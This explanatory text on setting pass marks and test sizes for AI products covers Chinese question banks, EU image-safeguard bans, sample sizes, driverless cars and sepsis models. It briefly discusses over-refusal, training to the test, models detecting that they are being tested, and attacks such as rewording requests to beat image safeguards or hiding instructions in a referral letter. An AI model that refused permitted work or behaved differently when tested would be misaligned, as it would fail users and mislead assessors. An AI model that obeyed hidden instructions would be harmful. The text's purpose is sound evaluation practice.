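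| Poor results for one group | Sensitivity in each group named beforehand | Fixed level | Shown to exceed 80% |

The program has to meet all four marks. If a good result on one measure could make up for a failure on another, the company would have combined the measures after all. The mark for groups is lower because each group has few cases, but a critic could fairly ask why any group should accept a lower mark.

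### China's question banks

China's rules for public generative AI services set numbers that the AI Act leaves out. The numbers first appeared in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. The Standardization Administration of China kept the main figures in *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025.

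Both documents list 31 risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", which include subversion of the state but also terrorism, violence and pornography. Nine are forms of discrimination. The other 14 include breaches of copyright and privacy, and seriously inaccurate content in fields such as medical information. The provider builds banks of test questions, draws a random sample from each and checks the model's answers.

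| What the provider tests | Minimum size of the bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in general | 2,000 questions: at least 50 for each of the first 17 risks and 20 for each of the others | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500, with at least 20 for each of the first 17 risks | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500, with at least 20 for each topic | 300 | At most 5% refused |
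| Training data, checked by hand | – | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | – | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |

The provider must also reject any training data source with more than 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content. The 2025 standard applies the training-data checks separately to text, images, audio and video.

The limit on refusals serves the same purpose as the limit on false alarms in the X-ray test. A model that refused every question would never produce a prohibited answer, but it would be useless. The questions a model should answer cover subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, where a cautious company might otherwise block all questions.

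Providers have some leeway on these numbers. In the 2024 document, the pass rates are requirements, but the sizes of the question banks are recommendations, which do not affect the assessment's overall conclusion. A provider that misses a requirement can explain why and either prove that another measure is equally effective or describe how it plans to comply. In the 2025 standard, the main requirements include the 90% rate for general answers and the 5% limit for sources of training data. The bank sizes, the refusal rates and the 96% and 98% marks for training data are in an appendix labelled "for reference".

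The tests also have no separate pass mark for any single risk, a gap that the X-ray criteria were designed to avoid. Terrorism might account for 50 of the 2,000 general questions, or 2.5%, and 20 of the 500 that the model should refuse, or 4%. A model that failed all of these would still usually pass both tests if it handled everything else well. Separate marks for the gravest risks would close the gap but would require more questions on each.

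### A ban without a number

The EU took the opposite approach in its ban on systems that produce realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban exempts a general image generator if its provider has reasonable and adequate safeguards. According to the explanatory recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the safeguards should "reliably prevent" such images. They are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or "sufficiently reduce" their likelihood. The recitals give no figure for either phrase.

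A provider that wants to test its generator has to decide what to count and then set the pass mark itself. Image generators usually produce a different picture each time, so a request that is refused once may succeed on a later attempt. If a prohibited request has a 1% chance of succeeding on each attempt, a user who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting the image. A sensible measure would therefore be the share of prohibited requests that succeed within a set number of attempts.

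The choice of test requests matters as much. Under the recitals, safeguards should withstand foreseeable workarounds that need no significant technical modification, so testers should include euphemisms, other languages and a series of small edits to an ordinary photograph, as well as blunt requests. They also need to set a limit on false alarms. The ban does not cover cartoons, medical images made with consent or realistic pictures that reveal no intimate parts, and a safeguard that blocked them would prevent lawful uses.

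Because the requirement refers to the state of the art, a provider could base the pass mark on existing products. It could run the same requests through leading competitors' generators and require its own to do at least as well. The pass mark would rise as safeguards improve, but it would be too low if the whole industry were lax.

When collecting evidence, testers can use photographs of volunteers who agree to the test, so that no unwilling person appears in the results. No such solution exists for child sexual abuse material. The recitals allow red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave) to check compliance with the ban, but only where national law provides a defence for it. The provider has to confirm with a lawyer that such a defence exists before this testing begins.

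### What the European standards settle

Harmonised standards are supposed to make the Act's broad requirements more specific, but so far they do this for the provider's organisation and hardly at all for its product. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents EN 18286 as the first published standard in support of the Act. The standard applies to every sector and sets requirements for a quality management system, which is the set of procedures and responsibilities a company uses to control its work. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that it was adopted on 12 July 2026 and applies from 14 October, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal. The Commission appears to have cited no other standard written for the Act.

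A company that follows EN 18286 gains a presumption of conformity for its quality management, but not for the accuracy of its X-ray program.

The most important standard for pass marks is prEN 18229-2, on accuracy and robustness, which was still a draft in January 2026. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect it to cover how to select, measure and validate metrics and what to document, but to let the provider set the acceptable level. Two more specific technical reports on accuracy, one for computer vision and one for language, are in preparation, but the researchers doubt that even these will settle which errors are acceptable. CEN-CENELEC's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*, also a draft, explains how the standards fit together, but following it will give no presumption of conformity.

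To speed up the work, CEN and CENELEC let a draft standard skip the formal vote if it gets a positive result in its public enquiry, and the drafters deal with any comments in the next version, according to *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A provider could therefore be following a standard with faults that reviewers have already pointed out. The European Commission checks each standard against the Act before citing it, according to its *General FAQ*, but outsiders have less opportunity to check. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, pressed the Commission for more openness in how CEN and CENELEC write the standards.

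### Training to the test, and leniency

When a pass mark is published, providers may learn to reach it without making the product much safer. China's system is vulnerable to this because providers write their own question banks. The 2025 standard also suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again. If the final test uses the same or very similar questions, the model may score 90% only because it has learned those questions.

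Practice on difficult questions can teach a model to handle similar requests from real users, but it makes the test results less reliable. The remedy is to keep the final questions from the developers, and preferably to have someone else write them. China's standard calls for new questions at least once a month, which helps if they differ in kind from the old ones rather than just paraphrasing them. Officials can also test the service with their own questions.

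When a requirement has no number, by contrast, a provider under pressure to launch can test its image generator with a few blunt requests, see them blocked and conclude that its safeguards are reliable. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues worry that compliance with the Act's accuracy rule could become similarly superficial, with providers reporting whatever scores developers normally use to compare models.

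They nevertheless defend the open wording, because no single threshold could suit every use the Act covers. This is convincing for the Act as a whole, which covers exam grading as well as lifts, but less so for a standard about one kind of product. Experts on chest X-rays could agree on a minimum sensitivity for programs that sort the images, and a provider with a good reason to depart from it could argue its case.

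Until someone writes such standards, the best protection against leniency is Article 9's requirement that the provider define its thresholds in advance. The provider should record each threshold, the date it was set, the reason for it and the alternatives rejected. A notified body assessing the X-ray program could then ask why the company chose 85% rather than 90%. For exam grading or credit scoring, where providers assess their own products, nobody outside the company has to ask that question before the product goes on sale.

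## How much testing is enough

A program that catches 9 of 10 collapsed lungs has the same score as one that catches 900 of 1,000, but a weaker program could get the first result by luck far more easily. A provider therefore has to set the number of test cases together with the pass mark. The arithmetic is simplest when the product must get through the test without a single failure.

### Tests that allow no failures, or very few

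The lift in an earlier example has a controller that stops the doors from closing on a passenger. Suppose its maker wants to show that the controller fails less than once in 1,000 times. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of success in any one trial is 1 − p, and the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. This assumes that the trials are independent, so that the outcome of one has no bearing on the next. The maker then asks how high p could be before a clean run became implausible, which by convention means a chance of 5%:

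(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate, is about 3/n. After 300 clean trials the limit is about 1 in 100, and after 3,000 it is about 1 in 1,000. The exact number of clean trials needed to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is 2,995.

A rule that allows no failures can reject good products. A controller that fails only once in 10,000 times has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 2,995 trials. The maker can instead plan a longer test that allows one or two failures. The calculation is the same, except that the 5% now covers the chance of any allowed number of failures, including none.

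| Failures allowed | Trials needed to rule out 1 in 1,000 | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 2,000 | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | about 4,740 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | about 6,290 | 39% | 97% |

The maker has to choose a row before starting. Suppose it plans 2,995 trials, sees one failure, and continues to 4,740 in the hope of passing under the rule that allows one failure. A controller that fails once in 1,000 trials on average then has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%.

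Testers also have to detect each failure. For language models, they often leave this to another AI model, a judge that reads the answers and marks the bad ones. If the judge misses one failure in five, the tester needs 3,744 clean trials instead of 2,995 to support the same claim, and must first measure how often the judge errs. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Feng and colleagues (2026) on correcting for an imperfect judge when certifying that a failure rate is below a set tolerance.

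### Sizing the test of the X-ray program

The X-ray program will miss some collapsed lungs, so its company needs a different calculation. The company has to show that the program's sensitivity exceeds 85%, and it believes the true figure is 90%. It accepts a 2.5% risk that a program with a sensitivity of exactly 85% would pass by luck. It also wants an 80% chance, called the *power* of the test, that its own program will pass if the sensitivity is in fact 90%.

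The size of the test determines its standard error, which is the typical distance between a score and the truth. For a sensitivity of p measured on n urgent cases, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). To hold lucky passes to 2.5%, the company must require a score 1.96 standard errors above 85%. To give a 90% program an 80% chance, that same score must lie 0.84 standard errors below 90%. Both distances have to fit into the five points between 85% and 90%, which gives:

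n = [(1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15) + 0.84 × √(0.90 × 0.10)) / 0.05]² ≈ 363

The program would have to catch about 322 of the 363 cases, or just under 89%.

If 5% of patients have an urgent condition, the company must collect X-rays from about 7,260 people to find 363 urgent cases. If only 1% do, as in the previous section's example, it needs X-rays from 36,300 people. Both numbers are far above 300, the median test size reported for cleared devices in the United States.

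The non-urgent images can be used to measure the false-alarm rate. Among 7,260 patients there would be 6,897 such images, just enough to show that the rate is below 10% if it is really 9%.

The number of cases depends above all on how far the program exceeds its mark:

| True sensitivity | Urgent cases needed to show more than 85% | Patients, if 5% are urgent |
|---|---|---|
| 87% | about 2,420 | about 48,300 |
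| 90% | 363 | 7,260 |
| 95% | 79 | 1,580 |

A company that is unsure of its program's true sensitivity should plan its test for the lower end of the range it considers plausible. If it plans for 95% and the true figure is 90%, an adequate program will probably fail the test.

To save money, the company could search hospital archives for urgent cases instead of waiting for them to arrive. This is legitimate because sensitivity does not depend on how common the condition is. But if the search relies on radiologists' reports, it will leave out every collapsed lung that the radiologist missed, and those are likely to be the hard cases.

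A company that compares its program with an existing product can use fewer cases if it runs both on the same images. Suppose the old program catches 348 of 400 urgent images and the new one catches 360. If the programs were tested on separate sets of patients, two equally good programs would differ by at least that much about 18% of the time. If they were tested on the same images, the company can set aside every case on which they agree. The new program might have caught 16 cases that the old one missed, and missed 4 that the old one caught. Two equally good programs would split those 20 disagreements at least that unevenly only about 1% of the time.

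Researchers who evaluate language models have adopted the same method. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Miller made the case for it in 2024, and Wang showed in 2025 that it can make a comparison several times more powerful. *evalci* (2026) describes a program that calculates how many test questions a comparison needs for 80% power. Its developers wrote it partly because Card and colleagues found in 2020 that standard-size language test sets were too small for many of the differences that papers reported as significant.

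### Cases that resemble each other

All these numbers hold only if the cases are independent, and X-rays from one hospital are not. They come from the same machines and staff, and often from similar patients. If the program performs badly on images from one hospital's portable machine, it will miss several cases there for the same reason.

The survey statistician Leslie Kish gave a simple correction, which is to multiply the required number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of cases from each hospital and r is the correlation between them. If r is 0, two cases from the same hospital are no more alike than any other two. If r is 1, every case from a hospital gives the same result, so 100 of them provide no more information than one.

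Suppose ten hospitals each supply 37 urgent cases and r is only 0.05. The factor is 1 + 36 × 0.05 = 2.8, so the 370 cases carry as much information as 132 independent ones. The company needs 363 × 2.8, or about 1,016 cases, which means 28 hospitals at 37 cases each. Taking 10 cases from each hospital instead would reduce the factor to 1.45 and the total to 527 cases, but the company would need 53 hospitals.

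Collecting more cases at the original ten hospitals would never be enough. If the correlation between cases at the same hospital is 0.05, then as the number of cases per hospital grows, the information from ten hospitals approaches that of only 10/0.05 = 200 independent cases. Recruiting a hospital usually costs more than collecting another X-ray, so companies are always tempted to collect more X-rays when they need more hospitals.

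Having few hospitals also makes r hard to estimate. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a conventional minimum of about 50 clusters for the usual corrections to work. It puts the real error rate of a nominal 5% test at 8% to 12% when there are 11 to 20 clusters. A test at ten hospitals would be at least as unreliable, although statisticians have methods for small numbers of clusters.

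For language models, the cluster is usually a question. A tester who asks 100 questions in ten paraphrases each gets 1,000 answers but not 1,000 independent results. China, for example, sets a 90% pass mark on a sample of 1,000 questions. If the questions were independent, a model whose true rate is 88% would pass by luck about 3% of the time. If they were 100 questions in ten wordings each, with a correlation of 0.5 between results for the same question, they would give about as much information as 182 independent ones, and the same model would pass about 20% of the time.

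This mistake seems to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that Messing found in 2026 that typical evaluations of language models give standard errors 40% to 60% too small. A published margin of plus or minus 2 points should then be between 3.3 and 5. The standard remedy, which Miller also recommends, is to average the answers to each question and treat the question as the unit of analysis.

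### Separate marks for groups, and repeated attempts

The X-ray company also has to show that sensitivity exceeds 80% in each group of patients it has named. If the true figure is 90% in every group, the company needs 108 urgent cases per group for an 80% chance of passing in that group. With four age groups, the chance of passing in all of them is only 41% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Raising that overall chance to 80% takes about 160 urgent cases in each group, or 640 in all, compared with the 363 needed for the main mark. If one group makes up a tenth of patients, the company would have to collect about 1,600 urgent cases to get 160 from that group, unless it recruited those patients specially.

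Requiring a pass in every group does not make it easier for a bad program to get through, because the program still has to be lucky in the group where it is bad. The risk of passing by luck rises when a program needs to succeed in only one of several groups. Suppose a program fails its overall mark and the company looks through 20 groups for one in which it did well, planning to narrow the intended purpose to those patients. If the true sensitivity is exactly at the mark in all 20 groups, and the groups do not overlap, the chance that at least one passes by luck is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%.

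Each new attempt at the whole test also gives a program another chance to pass by luck. A program with a true sensitivity of 85% has a 2.5% chance of passing on a single attempt, a 12% chance of passing at least once in five attempts and a 22% chance in ten. Reusing the same images to test successive updates creates a related problem, because the developers gradually learn what is in the set.

A provider can allow for several attempts if it declares them in advance, most simply by dividing the permitted error among them. Five attempts at 0.5% each keep the total within 2.5%, but each needs about 550 urgent cases instead of 363. For a search through groups, *evalci* offers Holm's procedure, which ranks the results from most to least convincing. With 20 groups, the most convincing result must meet a threshold of one-twentieth of the permitted error, the next one-nineteenth, and so on until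 a result fails. The software applies the correction to every comparison, including those a user might prefer not to report. It cannot correct for unrecorded tests, so an assessor should ask for a list of every attempt, including abandoned ones.

### Proving a car safe by driving it

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. They started from the 2013 death rate on American roads, 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the zero-failure rule, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher. Human drivers would cause about three deaths over that distance. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

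That is the easiest of the questions they asked, and it assumes a fleet that never kills anyone.

| What the driving must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failures, and so a rate no higher than human drivers' | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The failure rate to within 20%, if it equals human drivers' | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
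| A rate 20% below human drivers', with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

People often quote a figure of 5 billion miles to show that a self-driving car is 20% safer than human drivers, but that test has a power of only 50%, so a car that really was 20% safer would fail it half the time. Showing a 5% improvement takes 215 billion miles. Both distances are minimums because the calculation treats the death rate for human drivers as fixed and exactly known, but that rate fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013.

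*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticised estimates by RAND, Mobileye and Volvo for relying on the bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This barely affects the 5-billion-mile figure, because a fleet would cause about 43 deaths over that distance, enough for the bell curve to be reasonably accurate. The error is more serious for much safer cars. For a car that causes 80% fewer deaths than human drivers, Kalra and Paddock's formula gives 177 million miles, which is less than a flawless car would need to show that it merely matches human drivers. An exact calculation gives about 580 million miles. That is still a small fraction of 11 billion, so the size of the improvement matters more than any other assumption.

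A decade later, one company has driven far enough to test part of the argument. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. It estimates that they had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about 3 crashes instead of 58. Waymo considers the distance too short for a statistically significant result on deaths alone.

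Outside researchers have found a smaller but still large benefit on a different measure. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from a research institute funded by American insurers, covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. In Austin the rate was 4% higher, but the sample there was small, so that result is weak evidence about the cars overall. IIHS could not calculate rates for other companies because nobody requires them to publish their mileage.

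These miles are good evidence about Waymo's cars, but nearly all of them were driven after the cars had begun carrying the public, so they could not have justified the original release. The data also combine many versions of the software. Waymo acknowledges that dividing the data by version would reduce statistical power, and no version stays in use long enough to collect 275 million miles. The company bases each release on a safety case and uses the crash figures afterwards to check whether that process works.

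Regulators have also moved towards requiring more than test mileage. California's 2026 rules still set a minimum for each phase of testing, which Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reports as 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) lists the totals required before driverless commercial service as 100,000 and 1,000,000 miles, and notes that certain permit changes require more driving. By the rule of 3/n, 100,000 miles without a crash show only that the car crashes less than once in about 33,000 miles, which is 16 times the human rate of reported crashes in Kalra and Paddock's data. Driving that far is useful for exposing crude faults, but other evidence is needed to show that the car is safe. California also requires a structured safety case. The UN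 rules adopted in June rely on one too and, according to UN News, set credibility criteria for virtual testing tools.

How much test driving should raise confidence in a car's safety depends on how much confidence there was before. *Driving to Safety* treats a car as if nothing were known about it except its miles. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a system safety mailing list, one of the researchers who reworked the problem argues that this is unrealistic because nobody builds such a car without extensive precautions. It is more useful to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence those precautions already justify.

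In a simplified example, a car's death rate is either a tenth of the human rate or three times the human rate. An engineer who starts out 90% sure of the lower rate should be 92.5% sure after 10 million miles without a death. A sceptic who starts at 50% should reach 58%. They still disagree, and would have to settle the matter by examining the design and the other tests. The post acknowledges that strong claims remain hard to prove this way.

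### Rare catastrophes and deliberate misuse

A failure rate of 1 in 1,000, or even 1 in a million, is not reassuring when a single failure would kill hundreds of people. Ruling out a rate of 1 in a million takes 3 million trials without a failure. Testing enough is also difficult for widely used products, even when each failure is minor. If a chatbot holds 10 million conversations a day, it could still fail in nearly 10,000 of them daily after a test of 3,000 conversations found no failures.

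More trials help only if they resemble the conditions in which the product will fail. A driving system that has never been tested in a flooded underpass may fail in every one, and another 100 million dry miles would not reveal this. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) argues that random testing cannot provide enough evidence that driverless cars are safe, however many miles a company simulates, because the possible situations are practically endless and there are no meaningful criteria for judging how many of them the tests have covered. It also warns that a car that succeeds in the hardest situations may still fail in easier versions with fewer obstacles, so concentrating on the hardest situations is not enough either.

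Software failures can also happen at the same time. Human drivers make their mistakes separately, but a faulty update gives every car that installs it the same fault at once. Even an accurate average death rate per mile does not distinguish between 100 deaths spread over a year and 100 in an hour.

The rule of 3/n also fails for deliberate misuse, because it assumes that requests are drawn at random from the same population as the test, and attackers do not choose their requests at random. Suppose the safeguard on an image generator blocks all but one in a million wordings of a prohibited request. A test of 3,000 random wordings has a 0.3% chance of including one that gets through, so the generator will almost certainly pass. An attacker who keeps adjusting the request, using software to automate the work, may find one in an afternoon. From then on, the safeguard's failure rate is close to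 100% for that attacker and for anyone who copies the wording.

Testers can still use statistics to estimate the risk from attackers if they count attackers instead of requests. Suppose 30 independent teams, with similar skills and equipment, each spend a week trying to defeat the safeguard and none succeeds. The zero-failure rule then gives an upper bound of about 10% on the chance that another such team would succeed in a week. That is a weak bound for 30 weeks of expert work, and it applies only to teams with similar skills, equipment and time. If the true chance were 5% and 100 such teams tried after release, at least one would almost certainly succeed and could publish its method for others to use.

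## Laboratory tests, simulation and shared test facilities

A large test set is of little use if the diagnoses in it are wrong. A team therefore checks its data first, then runs the program on stored cases, and only later pays for skilled attackers, simulators and test sites. None of these tests puts a patient or a passer-by at risk. Because the cheaper tests come first, a bad program tends to fail before the team has spent much on it.

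### Checking the data

The X-ray company first compares its test images with its product's intended purpose. It confirms that they show adults without chest drains, counts how many come from each hospital and type of machine, and searches for duplicates. Then it checks the diagnoses. Ideally, two radiologists label each image separately and a third settles disagreements, using a CT scan if the patient had one the same day.

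Wrong labels limit the score that an accurate program can reach. If 5 of 100 images labelled as collapsed lungs are actually normal, a perfect program would flag only the other 95 and score 95%. A score of 99% should worry the team, because the program must have flagged at least four of the normal images too. It may have memorised the images or learned the labellers' habits.

Data checks are poor at revealing missing data. For example, a hospital may X-ray its sickest patients in bed with a portable machine and store those images in a separate archive. If the company doesn't receive them, its data may still look complete, and someone who knows the hospital has to point out the gap.

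### The held-out test set and data leakage

A held-out test set shows how well a program works on new patients who resemble those in its training data. The result is misleading if there is *data leakage*, where the program gets information about the right answers that it would not have in real use.

Leakage often happens because the same patient appears in both the training set and the test set. A patient with a collapsed lung may have an X-ray every day for a week, and a team that divides its collection by image will put some of those X-rays in each set. Suppose that a test has 400 urgent images, and 200 of them come from patients the program has already seen. The program catches 196 of those 200, but only 160 of the 200 from new patients. Its overall sensitivity is 89%, just enough to pass the 85% mark in a test of this size, although its sensitivity for new patients is 80%. Dividing the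 collection by patient prevents this problem.

Leakage can also occur when developers try 20 versions on the test set and keep the best, or when an input gives the answer away, as the chest drains did. A language model may have been trained on public web pages that contain the test questions.

A few simple experiments can expose these faults. The team can black out the lungs in every test image and run the program again. If the program still detects collapsed lungs better than chance, it is relying on something else in the picture. The team can also give every patient a random diagnosis and retrain the program. Because the diagnoses are now random, a score above chance suggests that the program is recognising patients who appear in both the training and test sets.

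Even a clean held-out test says little about other hospitals, so the team next needs data from places that played no part in development.

### Results in a new setting: the Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection in which the organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, an American hospital records software company, built a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis from those records. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic developed and validated it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

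Epic reported that its sepsis prediction tool scored 0.76 to 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect ranking. Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that the tool scored 0.63 when University of Michigan researchers tested it on their own hospital's patients, in a study published in 2021.

The researchers looked back at 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019, for which the model had calculated a score every 15 minutes. They counted a stay as involving sepsis if it met the US government's surveillance criteria, or if it had a diagnostic code for sepsis together with signs of inflammation and organ failure within six hours of one another. 2,552 stays (about 7%) met this definition.

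With the alert threshold set at a score of 6, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays, or 18% of all stays, but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases. Only about one in eight stays with an alert involved sepsis. Doctors had already treated most of these cases in time, which further limited the benefit to patients. The model identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received prompt antibiotics, or one for every 38 stays with an alert.

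Epic replied that a higher threshold, with fewer false alarms, would suit doctors and nurses, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. But a higher threshold would also miss more cases, and it would not change the score of 0.63, which takes every possible threshold into account. One of the Michigan researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition of sepsis relied on billing codes and was not the one that matters to patients. Both scores may therefore be correct for the definitions of sepsis they used.

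The model also had a form of leakage. One of its inputs was whether the patient had received antibiotics, and a doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the doctor's suspicion could raise the model's score. Kamran and colleagues later tested the model on 77,582 patients. 2 Minute Medicine's *Artificial intelligence prediction model demonstrates limited potential for early sepsis detection* reports that it scored 0.62 on predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and did worse on those made before the first sign of treatment.

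Other hospitals have had very mixed results with the original model. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 across outside tests, and TechTarget reports an average of 0.65 in a review by researchers at Northwell Health. The model did worse at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

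Performance does not always fall in a new setting. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested Duke University's Sepsis Watch on 205,005 encounters in the emergency departments of another health system, and it scored between 0.906 and 0.960.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using data from its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems. It scored between 0.82 and 0.92, an improvement on the original's 0.65 to 0.84 at the same sites. But when the researchers set the threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 74% and 87% of the patients flagged did not have sepsis. That threshold was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss far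 more cases than it expected. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the original version.

The hospitals in that study were already acting on the new model's alerts, which may have made its results look better. An alert can prompt a doctor to order a blood culture and antibiotics, and both orders are part of the study's definition of sepsis. A silent test avoids this problem because the model runs in the background and staff don't see its scores. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, did this for 198,494 encounters at nine hospitals in one health system. The model's performance, calculated from the same scores, was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis the researchers applied.

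The mix of patients mattered even more. Under the definition used to train it, the model scored 0.89 overall but only 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department. About two-thirds of all encounters were with people who went home from the emergency department, and few of them had sepsis. Easy cases like these can lift an overall score, as the images with chest drains did.

A provider that wants outside results before release should fix the definition, the threshold and the mix of patients before it sees any data. If the score drops almost to chance, it should suspect an error in the test. For example, the outside hospital may record temperatures in Celsius when the program expects Fahrenheit. Such a mismatch is worth fixing, and also worth reporting because a customer could make the same mistake.

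### Degraded input and deliberate attack

Testers use stress tests to look for the conditions in which a product stops working. For the X-ray program, they can blur, darken, crop or rotate the images in small steps and record where sensitivity falls below the pass mark. They can also send it a child's X-ray, or a picture of a hand, to see whether it gives a warning or just returns a confident score.

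A model should be tested separately on cases with missing input. Epic advises hospitals to disregard the second version's scores during the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, because those scores vary too much. Wong and colleagues followed this advice, which excluded 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. Excluding these cases is reasonable if the study reports it, as this one does. But a hospital that read only the headline result would not know that the model gave no reliable scores for those patients before their sepsis began.

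Artificial blur only roughly imitates the images from an ageing X-ray machine, and testers can degrade images only in ways they have thought of. A suspiciously good result can be a sign of a faulty test. If sensitivity stays at 90% on images too blurred for any radiologist to read, the test software may have skipped the blurring step, or the AI product may be relying on a label in the corner of the image.

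Skilled attackers look for failures that ordinary variation would take years to produce. They might change a few pixels in a scan so that the product misses a collapsed lung, break into the server that orders the queue, or hide instructions in a referral letter that a language model will read. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one may only mean that the attackers lacked skill or time. The provider can check this by planting a known weakness and seeing whether they find it. General-purpose models may also detect that they are being tested, a complication covered in a later section.

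### How a simulator earns trust

A simulator can run situations that are too slow, rare or dangerous to stage. The Hamburg researchers simulated 11,000 days at a hospital to learn how long patients might queue, which is longer than any hospital could wait for real results. Anyone can adjust a simulator until it reproduces data they have already seen, so it should be trusted only once it has predicted the results of real runs that nobody used to tune it.

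Suppose a hospital has 60 days of timings from its X-ray department. The team tunes the simulator on 40 of them and then freezes it. Before looking at the other 20 days, the team writes down predictions for their average and longest waits, along with the largest error it will accept. Those 20 days should include some unusual ones, such as a day when a radiologist was ill, because the team wants to use the simulator for a queue that does not exist yet. A simulator that passes may still rest on a false assumption, such as that radiologists keep the same pace when ten urgent images arrive in a row. The team can check that only by observing a sorted queue.

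A simulator's overall agreement with physical tests can be as misleading as a diagnostic program's overall accuracy. Suppose engineers run an automated parking system through 50 scenarios, both on a test track and in simulation. The car fails to stop in five of the track runs. The simulator reproduces one of these failures and shows the car stopping in every other run. The two agree in 46 of 50 scenarios, or 92%, but the simulator has missed four of the five failures it was built to find. The engineers should report the agreement on failures separately.

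Comparing a simulator with real runs justifies trusting it only in similar conditions. Fifty real runs on dry concrete don't show whether the simulator is accurate on snow. Engineers can find some faults without any real runs, for example if the result changes when they shorten the simulator's time steps, or if the simulated car avoids a collision by driving through a kerb.

### The complete product on a test site

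Finally, the team brings the software, equipment and people together in a place where mistakes are harmless. For health products, TEF-Health's *Unlocking Health* (2026), the brochure of an EU-funded test network, gives anatomical models, cadavers and motion laboratories as examples. It also describes a 1,600-square-metre simulation centre at the Charité hospital in Berlin.

A mock reading room would be enough to test the X-ray program. A radiologist works through a prepared list of cases while testers cut the network connection or send two urgent cases at once. This can reveal faults in how components work together, even when each works well separately. For instance, the program may flag the right image while the hospital's viewing software still sorts images by time of arrival.

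The testers should also run a version of the product with a known fault. If it passes, the test cannot detect that fault. Repeating an identical run shows how much the results vary by chance. A mock reading room cannot reproduce a tired radiologist at the end of a night shift with a telephone ringing. To test the product under those conditions, the provider needs a trial in real use, which the next section covers.

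### The EU's shared test facilities

Few small companies have a mock hospital or a farm to test on, so the EU and its member states fund four networks called Testing and Experimentation Facilities. TEF-Health covers healthcare, agrifoodTEF covers farming and food, AI-MATTERS covers manufacturing, and CitCom.ai covers cities, including energy and transport. The European Commission puts their budgets at €40 million to €60 million each, and over €220 million in total. According to the European Digital Innovation Hubs Network, half of the money comes from the EU's Digital Europe Programme and the rest from national and other sources, and the facilities have sites in 16 member states.

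The facilities are meant for products that already work in a laboratory. Officials place these products at levels 6 to 8 on a nine-point scale of technological readiness, where level 6 is a demonstration in a realistic environment and level 8 is a complete system.

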